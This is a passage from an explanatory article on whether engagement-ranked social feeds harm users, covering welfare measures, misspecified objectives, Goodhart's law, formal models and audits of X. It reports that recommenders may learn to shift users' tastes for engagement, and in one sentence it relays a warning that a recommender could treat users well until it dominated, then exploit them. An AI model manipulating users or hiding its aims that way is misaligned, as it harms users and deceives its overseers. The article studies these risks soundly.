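| No material gap | Users rate the posts they see about as highly as the available alternatives, and they are no better off under another ranking | A feasible change to the ranking that makes users lastingly better off |
| Conflict of interest | The company learns of a harm and leaves it in place when removing it would cost money | The company gives up money for good to remove harms that no outsider was pressing it about |
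| Misspecified objective | The effect surprises the company, which tries to remove it and does better by its own long-run measures when it succeeds | The company foresaw the effect and was content with it |
| Unintended route | Users' tastes move in directions that raise engagement, and move more when the system optimises further ahead | Tastes move no more under a far-sighted system than under a short-sighted one, or no more than they would without any ranking |

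### Better off by what measure?

Whether a feed is good for its user depends on whether we judge welfare by satisfaction, considered preference, well-being or willingness to pay. For example, a man might argue about politics on his phone until one in the morning and rate his satisfaction with the posts at four out of five. Looking back over a month of such nights, he wishes he had spent half as much time on the app. On a well-being questionnaire, he reports being as content with his life as he was before he joined. He would want $30 a month to give up the app, because his football team arranges its matches there.

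Evidence about satisfaction is the easiest to collect. A platform can put a question under a random sample of posts, so it doesn't have to rely on the few people who press feedback buttons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what staff from seven large platforms had learned about such questions. The wording matters a great deal. For example, users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. They also rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and asking if a post was worth their time sets a low bar. A company can also pick the question that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of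 misinformation.

Since few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. A company that says it ranks by satisfaction may therefore be ranking by an inaccurate prediction of it.

Stray and colleagues suggest learning people's considered preferences (what they would want after reflection) by showing them a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking how well it matches their goals. People in the technology industry call versions of this idea "the regret test". Such a test would detect the late-night arguments, which satisfaction ratings miss. But people asked to reflect may give the answer they think is respectable. If a video service filled its home page with the documentaries its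 subscribers said they wanted, and more of them cancelled, it would be hard to tell whether the service had followed their true preferences or ignored them.

Well-being questionnaires, which ask about mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life, come closest to measuring what most people mean by being better off, but so much else affects the answers that a feed's effect is hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to a ranking typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An average effect that small can still hide serious harm to some users. If a feed lowers the well-being of one user in ten by 0.3 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.03. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, so a null result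 from a smaller study is weak evidence against such harm.

Economists can measure the benefit in money by asking what people would pay to keep a service, or by inferring it from their purchases. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a field experiment of this type, in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. Willingness to pay gives more weight to people with more money. It also counts compulsive purchases, such as a smoker's cigarettes, as benefits. The $30 in the example is mostly the value of the football team.

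Three of these standards treat welfare as getting what one wants, in some sense of "wants". Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation, and they dispute the common justification that a recommendation is good because it satisfies preferences. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, offer a more practical approach based on measurement theory from social science, in which designers first say what they value, then build a measure of it, then check whether the measure captures it. Anyone who claims that a feed is misaligned could follow the same steps. A finding that holds on two measures with different weaknesses, such as satisfaction and considered preference, is stronger evidence than a bigger finding on only one of them.

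### Heavy use and bad content

Heavy use of a feed doesn't show whether it is good for its users. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the empty bowl is equally good evidence for both. The same problem affects defenders of feeds, who often point out that billions of people choose to use them, and critics who cite hours of use as proof of addiction. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a 2025 study of Netflix, is more careful. It estimates how much viewing the recommender adds but makes no precise claim about welfare, because the same choices can arise from mechanisms with different welfare implications.

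Short surveys at the end of a visit could help distinguish the cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people report more or less satisfaction after longer sessions. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if posts are more likely to make users continue on impulse than to make them want to continue on reflection. A real survey would need to compare each person's long sessions with their own short ones, since people who are already miserable may scroll for longer.

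Ratings of individual posts are more direct evidence of whether there is a gap, provided that the survey includes posts the system didn't select. Using only the posts people saw can mislead. Suppose a feed shows only posts with either high predicted engagement or high quality. Any low-quality post in the feed must then have high predicted engagement, so quality and engagement will seem to conflict among the posts shown even if they are unrelated across all available posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the relationship from such data, although many of the platform staff they consulted believed that the conflict was real and large. If users do rate the unselected posts more highly, this shows that there is a gap but not whose fault it is.

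A feed full of hostile or false posts is also ambiguous because users may want such posts, or publishers may produce little else. If publishers have learned from years of engagement ranking that these posts get seen, then the ranking caused the problem. But an audit that compares the feed with the posts available on the same day would miss this, because the available posts would already be hostile or false.

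### Switching the ranking off

Experiments avoid some of these problems. Several platforms keep a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spend substantially less time on the service and return less often. All four hypotheses predict this, since people might leave because the feed got worse or because they no longer felt compelled to use it. Measuring users' welfare as well would help distinguish the hypotheses, but only a few outside researchers have been able to do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that owners rarely permit research that might embarrass them.

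Even a well-run experiment compares only two particular feeds. Switching off the ranked feed can remove its filters and quality penalties along with engagement prediction. Some studies have found more untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, but this may be because it lacked those filters. Measuring the effect of engagement prediction would require removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

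These experiments also change the feed for only a small share of users, so the participants' friends still see the ranked feed and publishers still write for it. If ranking does most of its harm by changing what people post, users with the changed feed will look like those without it. An experiment that switched the ranking off for a whole country or a self-contained community could detect such effects, but it would cost the company far more.

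### Looking further ahead

Changing someone's tastes takes time, and the extra engagement comes later. It therefore helps a system that engineers reward for a month's engagement, but not one that picks each post only for the response to that post. If a feed raises engagement by changing its users' tastes, the changes should be larger when the system optimises over a longer period. The other hypotheses don't predict this pattern, which makes it one of the few observations that could specifically show that a system raises engagement in a way its engineers didn't intend.

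The test must compare far-sighted and short-sighted systems, because both can change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated the two in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, and even the short-sighted one moved users' preferences, though less. They also compared both with a recommender that picks at random, to approximate how tastes would drift anyway. On a real platform, a far-sighted system may keep people on the site for longer, and they might change more simply because they see more. Researchers would therefore have to compare users who had viewed similar amounts.

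Knowing how far ahead a ranking model is trained to optimise doesn't settle whether the system will learn to change its users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, and revealed if the learning process would find that behaviour given enough training. The incentive is pursued only if the system actually behaves that way. Training a model on the next click may not teach it to change users for later gains, but a slower process that repeatedly keeps the best-performing models can select those that perform better by changing users. Repeated A/B tests might do the same for a feed, although choosing among a few weights gives much less scope than their simulation, in which the outer process copied whole models. If a study finds no change in users, the incentive may still be present, and the system may only have lacked the data or capacity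 to exploit it.

A change in taste may also be welcome, as when recommendations lead someone to love opera. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate such changes from unwanted ones. Researchers also need to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and a feed that gave them more tastes like that would have changed them against their will.

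### Did the operator want it?

Distinguishing misalignment from intended optimisation requires a definition of intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues review one inspired by criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The definition was written for AI systems, but it suits companies better because they leave memos, test results and minutes. Benefit is only one of the four conditions, so a company's profit from compulsive use doesn't prove that the company intended it.

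For any particular effect, we can ask whether the operator foresaw it, whether they endorse it once they know about it, whether they tried to remove it, and whether the attempt worked.

| Foresaw | Endorses | Tried to remove | Worked | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | – | Intended optimisation, and a conflict of interest if users lose |
| No | Yes | No | – | An accident the company adopted, and a conflict of interest from then on |
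| Yes | No | No | – | A cost to users that the company regretted and accepted |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | A misspecified objective, since corrected |
| No | No | Yes | No | A misspecified objective that the company cannot yet correct |

The last row is the strongest case for calling a feed misaligned AI in the sense that worries safety researchers, because the owner wants the system to behave differently and can't make it do so. But the failure counts only if the owner made a serious attempt. Stray and colleagues say that when platforms want to reduce a type of content, staff usually identify it, build a labelled dataset or a metric to detect it, and change the ranking to show less of it. Each step leaves records, so an investigator can check whether a company that claims to have tried did more than identify the content.

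The operator is also thousands of people, so a researcher may foresee an effect that no executive hears about, and the executives may have arranged not to hear about it. Some philosophers hold that a person can manipulate others unintentionally, by pursuing an aim and being reckless about the means. A company fits that description if it rewards teams for increasing the time users spend on its platform and never asks how they increased it.

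Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something: the company's overall goals, a team's targets for the next six to twelve months, the measures used to decide whether to launch a feature, and the terms in the ranking formula. Launch tests typically run for a week or two. If they reward something that the company's annual goals do not, then regardless of anyone's intent, the objective is misspecified somewhere between those goals and the launch measures.

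A company's actions at its own expense are better evidence than its statements. Its conduct is easier to interpret if we know how a fix affects long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. If removing a harm raises retention, the old ranking was failing by the company's own standard. According to *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, one possible reason recommenders are not already aligned is that aligned ones would not be worth much money. A gain in retention counts against that explanation. If the fix permanently lowers retention and the company rejects it, the natural explanation is a conflict of interest. If the company accepts the loss, it must want something besides retention, though that could be good relations with advertisers or regulators.

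The measurement has to run for months or years, because early effects can reverse. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. At Facebook, users whose feeds lacked some quality penalties were more active after one month but less active after two years. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have misjudged its own interests. Platform staff also told Cunningham and colleagues that there is no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-term retention, so some misspecification is likely even at a company that cares only about retention.

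### How far one reversal should move us

Suppose a company makes a profitable change to its feed, then reverses it after scores on its user satisfaction survey fall. An observer wants to know why the company made the change. It may have wanted satisfied users and used short-term profit as a stand-in (a misspecified objective), or it may have been willing to trade their satisfaction for profit (a conflict of interest). Before the reversal, she thinks the two explanations are equally likely. All numbers in this example are invented.

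She estimates that a company with a misspecified objective would reverse 60% of such changes. It would keep the rest because surveys are noisy and managers defend their projects. A company with a conflict of interest would reverse 20%, mostly for fear of bad press. By Bayes' rule, her odds after the reversal are her odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of these two chances:

1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 3

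Odds of three to one mean that an observer who began at 50% would now put the probability of a misspecified objective at 75%. A more suspicious observer who began at 20% would reach only 43%. If the company had kept the change, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.80, and the first observer would have dropped to 33%.

The circumstances matter as much as the act. If a newspaper had published the survey before the company acted, both kinds of company would have been more likely to back down. If their chances of doing so were 90% and 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

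How she heard about the reversal also matters. Suppose the company faced ten independent decisions, and its press office told her only that there had been at least one reversal. A company with a misspecified objective would almost certainly have one to report, but a company with a conflict of interest would have one 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, so she should raise her probability of a misspecified objective from 50% to just 53%. If she could see all ten decisions and found six reversals, she should raise it to 98%.

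## When does maximising engagement leave users worse off?

A company can reverse a harmful change only if it notices the harm, but the change may look like a success in its engagement figures. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how this can happen. Most of these models don't assume that the company has bad motives, so any loss to users in them comes from what the company measures.

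The general worry is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a runner who aims for a faster time usually does become a better runner. The useful question is what must be true of a measure for pursuing it to backfire.

### Picking from the extreme end

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of maximising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal (which they call the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law).

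An invented example shows how selecting more strictly for engagement can make a feed worse for its users. Suppose that posts vary in value to the reader from 0 to 10, with every value equally common, and that predicted engagement equals that value plus a bonus for provocation. The bonus is zero for 99 posts in 100 and between 20 and 1,000 for the remaining one. If a feed shows the 5% of posts with the highest predicted engagement, their average value is 8.8. If it shows only the top 1%, every post is provocative and the average value drops to 5, no better than a random selection. X's feed is about that selective, showing 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

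Maximising engagement can also serve users well. If a few posts are extremely valuable to the reader, such as news of a friend's baby, and no post gets a comparable boost in engagement from being provocative, the valuable posts fill the top of the ranking. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart, where the goal (value to the reader) has a heavier tail than the gap between the goal and the measure (engagement), so optimising the measure stays useful.

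In the example, provocative posts were as valuable on average as other posts. If their average value were 2, the top 1% would be worse than a random selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies such links between the goal and the gap. In one of its cases, the strong law holds but the goal falls faster when extreme gaps are rarer, the reverse of what one might expect from the tail alone. To predict how engagement ranking affects a feed, we would need to know which posts get more engagement than their value warrants, as well as how many do.

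### Leaving something out of the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a designer who values several attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that includes only some of them. They assume that the designer always prefers more of each attribute and that the attributes compete for limited resources. The system then increases its objective step by step until it can increase it no further.

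One of their illustrations is a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and adds the four together. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so only these go into the objective. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

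| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | What the designer values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (chronological feed) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Overall value to the designer also rises at first, because the early changes greatly increase revenue and quality while only slightly reducing diversity and well-being. Past the middle row, the losses outweigh each further gain in revenue. A company that checked its results early would have good reason to think its objective was sound.

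The loss in the table is small because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation will end below it if at least one unmentioned attribute has no floor or a low enough one. This holds for every optimisation method and every choice of attributes to mention, as long as some are left out. The theorem also requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. Resources are limited, so the system can keep raising revenue only by taking more and more from well-being. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, while the damage to well-being keeps growing.

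The theorem fits real feeds only loosely because it assumes the system pursues a fixed objective to the end, whereas operators often adjust their ranking weights. The paper shows that every step can be an improvement if the designer keeps updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the time, and the system moves slowly and wastes nothing. In the table, the designer would stop at the middle row. But this designer can see how all four attributes are doing, including well-being, and a company that could do that would need a proxy much less.

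In this model, the designer is the one who loses, so it describes a misspecified objective. It also gives very little information about the users, who never decide to leave.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user in more detail. Each person has an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate self, who thinks ahead. The platform wants only to make users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. Four quantities describe a session:

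- Value (v̄) is the average benefit that an item gives the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, with no thought of leaving.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would have gained by spending the time for one item on something else.

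A session has two phases. While the deliberate self is interested, each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the two phases gives:

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

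Expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self foresees all this. If the expected utility is negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Two hypothetical services start with the same content and the same user, with W = 1. One adds history documentaries, which hold the user's considered interest for longer. The other adds clips of quarrels, which are no more valuable than the original content but harder to stop watching.

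| Content | Value | Span | Moreishness | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More documentaries | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some quarrels | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More quarrels | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Most engaging level of quarrels | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both services can lengthen a session from five items to ten. The documentaries double the user's utility, and the quarrels reduce it to zero. The session lengths are identical, so neither company could tell from them which kind of service it was running. An outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would have the same difficulty if the plug-in learned only from what the user watched.

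The last row explains why engagement rises steadily as the second company adds quarrels, until the user deletes the account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. This is because, as long as the user gets some value from a visit, the platform can reduce that value to gain more viewing time.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose that the value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.55, utility now rises from 5 to about 6.5 and viewing rises from 5 items to 6.2. Beyond that point, utility falls while viewing keeps rising. Engagement peaks at 14.5 items, when moreishness is about 0.9, and utility is again zero. A company in this position could run several successful experiments,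 confirm with surveys that users were happier each time, and then make users worse off by increasing moreishness further.

Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even when users have no impulse problem. A short video that shows a user how to fix a leaking tap might have a value of 6 and a span of 0, giving a utility of 5 from one item. A ten-part series might have a value of 1.3 per item and a span of 0.9, which keeps the user for ten items but gives a utility of only 3. The paper proves that whenever different content maximises engagement and utility in this model, the more engaging content is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value, like the series.

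Engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much users can lose under these conditions. If moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed would hold the user for five items, then maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most 0.61 out of about 5. The limit grows with session length, so it is less reassuring for services that people use for hours. If Lerman is right that behavioural data mostly record fast, reactive responses, many feeds fail the first condition. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for any service that carries both family news and spam.

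The number of videos a page offers also matters, because any of the thumbnails can set off the user's impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. The number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though the paper includes a constructed example in which more choice would give the user higher utility and shorter sessions.

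Two assumptions in this model are open to dispute. It counts only the deliberate self's benefit as welfare, so someone who thinks a silly half-hour has value in itself would find a smaller gap. It also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. Users in the model can therefore be worse off than they would be with a better feed, but not worse off than they would be without the platform, because anyone who expected that would stay away. If people underestimate how long they will stay, using the platform can leave them worse off than not using it, and they may keep coming back anyway.

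### Users who try to train the feed

Users who understand how a feed learns can change their behaviour to improve it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-selves model to these users. The deliberate self decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The user weighs today's enjoyment against the quality of later recommendations, so in this model, whether the feed serves the user depends partly on how far ahead the user looks.

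Suppose that skipping a tempting video costs a user 1 point of enjoyment now and makes every later visit better by 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) For someone who values each visit at 95% of the one before, the later gains are worth 1.9 points, so they should skip the video, while someone who values each visit at 80% of the one before gains only 0.4 and should watch it. Two people with the same tastes could therefore end up with very different feeds, and the more impatient person would probably get the worse feed.

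Other recent theory distinguishes what tempts people from what is good for them. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Anwar and Hardt show that recommenders can exploit this difference by steering users towards options with high engagement but low satisfaction.

### Never finding out what someone loves

Users can lose out even if they don't act on impulse and always choose what they like best. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items. The user picks one or neither, with some randomness in each choice to allow for mood. Popular items suit everyone moderately well, while niche items suit a few fans extremely well and everyone else badly. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, that person values niche items at 999 and the others value them at −1, so their average value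 across users is zero.

Engagement is the proportion of rounds in which the user picks something. When popular items have a value of 1, users offered two of them pick something 84% of the time, but non-fans offered one popular and one niche item do so only 76% of the time. To find the fans, the platform has to offer niche items to everyone, which makes those rounds slightly worse for nearly everyone. The paper proves that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never offer a niche item.

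Besbes and colleagues compare this popular-only policy with one that starts by offering one item of each type and goes back to popular items once the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. The second policy never measures utility. The table compares the two policies for platforms that give different weight to future rounds. A discount factor of 0 means the platform cares only about the current round, and 0.99 means it values each round at 99% of the one before.

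| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss of engagement shrinks because it occurs almost entirely in the first round or two, when most users reveal that they aren't fans. The benefit to the fans continues for as long as they use the service. Engagement barely reflects this benefit because a choice counts the same whether the user is mildly pleased or delighted. Finding a fan can raise that person's engagement from 84% to at most 100%, however much they love the item.

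These are the most striking figures in the theoretical literature, but they need qualifying. The 53.7% averages a huge gain for a tiny group with no gain for nearly everyone else. It depends on the value of the popular items, and would fall to about 27% if that value were 3 instead of 1. The table also assumes that fans are vanishingly rare.

The paper's formulas imply that a platform with a discount factor of 0.99 would gain engagement from exploring if more than about one user in 160 was a fan. Maximising engagement therefore leaves users worse off only when their tastes are rare and the platform doesn't look far enough ahead to gain from serving them.

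Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that knows nothing about tastes in advance, with the appeal of niche items varying continuously. The same pattern appeared when few users liked the niche items. Their model leaves out boredom, changing tastes and inconsistent preferences, and it has only one kind of niche item.

In this model, the company loses almost nothing in the long run by adopting the remedy, which makes a misspecified objective a more natural explanation than a conflict of interest. But engagement falls by 10.6% in the first round of the mixed policy, so a company that judged the policy by that round would probably drop it.

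Ranking can also make niche content disappear. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six users and three content providers, each of whom quits unless at least two users see their work. If the system always matches users with the provider they like best, one provider gets a single user and quits. Total user benefit then falls from about 10 per period to about 8, because that user now gets nothing. If the system instead sends two users to a provider they like very slightly less, all three providers stay and the total remains close to 10. Matching users with their favourite provider already maximises the benefit of each recommendation to the user, so a perfect measure of how much people value each post would not prevent the loss.

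### A toy society

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates effects on a whole community. People on a network play a game with their neighbours in which each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Anyone connected to a cheat can ask a recommender for a new neighbour, and Carvalho counts these requests as engagement. He measures social good by the proportion of people who end up cooperating.

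Engagement and cooperation conflict in this set-up because people only want a new neighbour when they have a cheat for a neighbour, so a recommender that brings about universal cooperation receives no further requests. Carvalho used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to produce some recommenders that maximised requests and others that maximised cooperation, on networks of 10 to 500 people. The engagement maximisers generally left few cooperators, although the best of them in the network of 30 left about half the population cooperating. A rule meant to help, matching cooperators with cooperators and cheats with cheats, produced less cooperation than matching people at random, perhaps because segregated cheats had no cooperators to copy.

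Carvalho then let recommenders compete in a network of 1,000 people, who could switch to the recommender used by a neighbour who was doing better. Training recommenders at that size took too much computing power, so Carvalho used simple rules instead. The "aligned" recommender suggested random cooperators, and the "engagement" recommender suggested random people. Under a third, local rule, people leaving a cheat found new neighbours among that cheat's contacts.

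| Recommenders at the start | Cooperators at the end | Requests | Final share of the starting majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 6% | 71,000 | – |
| Local only | 0% | 34,000 | – |
| Aligned only | 52% | 35,000 | – |
| 90% local, 10% engagement | 0% | 39,000 | 93% |
| 90% local, 10% aligned | 36% | 225,000 | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% | 418,000 | 44% |

The aligned recommender spread from a tenth of the population to more than half, even when it competed with an engagement recommender that nearly everyone used at the start. Cooperation rose from 6% to 47%. The engagement recommender could not displace the local rule.

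This is weak evidence that competition would improve real feeds. The engagement recommender was a poor stand-in for an engagement maximiser, because the contest between the two recommenders produced almost six times as many requests as it did alone. Switching was also easy, since users kept their neighbours when they changed recommender. That is closer to a network that lets users choose among ranking systems than to most social networks, where leaving the company's feed means leaving one's friends. Carvalho also warns that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat users well until it dominated, then exploit them.

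### Looking for a gap on a real platform

These papers prove that engagement can rise while users become worse off, and they identify conditions under which it will. But none of them estimates its quantities on a real platform, so they don't show whether YouTube's or TikTok's users are worse off, or by how much. They also mostly assume that tastes are fixed, which leaves out recommenders that change what people want.

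Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator could look for a gap by counting the people who stay away. If a service has many users like the one in the earlier table, but with outside options spread evenly between 0 and 2, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.75 lengthens the average session from five items to eight, a gain of 60%. But people with something better to do stop coming, and the number of visitors falls by 37.5%, so total viewing doesn't change. An operator that tracked only session length would see an improvement and miss the fall in visitors, which would be a reason to worry.

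It could also ask people how much they want to watch. If they want five items but watch eight, the three unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.75. In the case where moreish content was also more valuable, the best feed for the user still included about one unwanted item per session, so eliminating unwanted viewing would be the wrong target.

A third option is to insert breaks. In the model, a break is an item with no value and no moreishness that leaves the user's interest unchanged. If one item in ten, on average, is a break, people stay on the feed with a moreishness of 0.75 for 7.6 items instead of 8, and their utility rises from 2 to 2.4. On the feed with no moreishness, the same breaks lengthen sessions from 5 items to 5.6, counting the breaks, and utility falls from 5 to 4.4 because the breaks only interrupt. The operator could therefore tell which kind of feed it had by whether sessions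 got shorter or longer, provided that breaks affect people as the model assumes.

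## Do feeds show people what they say they value?

Outside researchers can copy a person's feed and ask them about the posts, though only the operator can insert breaks into the feed. Most researchers who have done this chose X (formerly Twitter), where users can open either a ranked feed or one limited to the accounts they follow. Some asked people whether they wanted particular posts, while others asked about people's values in general and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts.

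### Asking about particular posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it hard to report only the comparisons that turn out well.

A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each participant's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged all the posts, usually about twenty, in random order. They said which emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it. For political posts, they also said which way the post leaned and whether its author was hostile to the other side.

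| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
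| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 would mean that a random political post from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed 70% of the time, and a difference of −0.18 would mean that readers wanted the ranked feed's post less 55% of the time. Ranking therefore showed people political posts that were much angrier and that they wanted slightly less.

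Overall, readers wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's, so the ranking presumably did better on subjects other than politics. This counts against the claim that the whole ranked feed is worse for its users than a chronological one. But the advantage is very small, given that the ranking uses years of a person's history while a chronological feed sorts only by time.

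Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms choose rankings that bring people back. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including sadness and anxiety. These were reactions to single posts, so they don't show lasting changes in anyone's mood or opinions.

The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They also had to judge posts one by one, unlike people reading a feed. Their answers about wanting "tweets like" a given author's may have reflected their opinion of the author as well as the post.

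Using a chronological feed as the baseline is also open to dispute. Its advantage is that Twitter users could actually switch to it, as Milli and colleagues noted in a 2023 preprint of the audit. But it favours whoever has just posted, so it is not what people would choose post by post. Ranking also shapes the chronological feed, both by changing what authors write and by showing people accounts that they then follow. If this makes the chronological feed angrier, the audit understates how much anger ranking adds.

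### Giving people the posts they asked for

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each participant. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. The posts in this feed were happier than those in Twitter's, and less angry, partisan and hostile.

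Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer posts by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. They saw about as many attacks on the opposing party as before. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ detectably between the new feed and Twitter's. The new feed would give readers what they asked for, but they might also lose touch with how their opponents think.

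An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the reverse for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but their own political party partly on reflection. If so, ranking by what people say they want would correct the racial and religious bias but preserve the political one.

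The echo chamber may also be avoidable. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to promote. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without adding posts from the reader's own side. With only three possible scores for twenty posts, ties are common, so even a mild tie-breaking rule can change a feed a great deal.

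### Comparing the feed with people's values

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values instead of about posts. They used quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements then rated how strongly each post expressed each value.

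The researchers treated the Following feed as the pool of posts X could choose from, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in For You. The likelihood rose most for posts about tradition, following rules and security in society, and fell most for posts about caring for others and being dependable.

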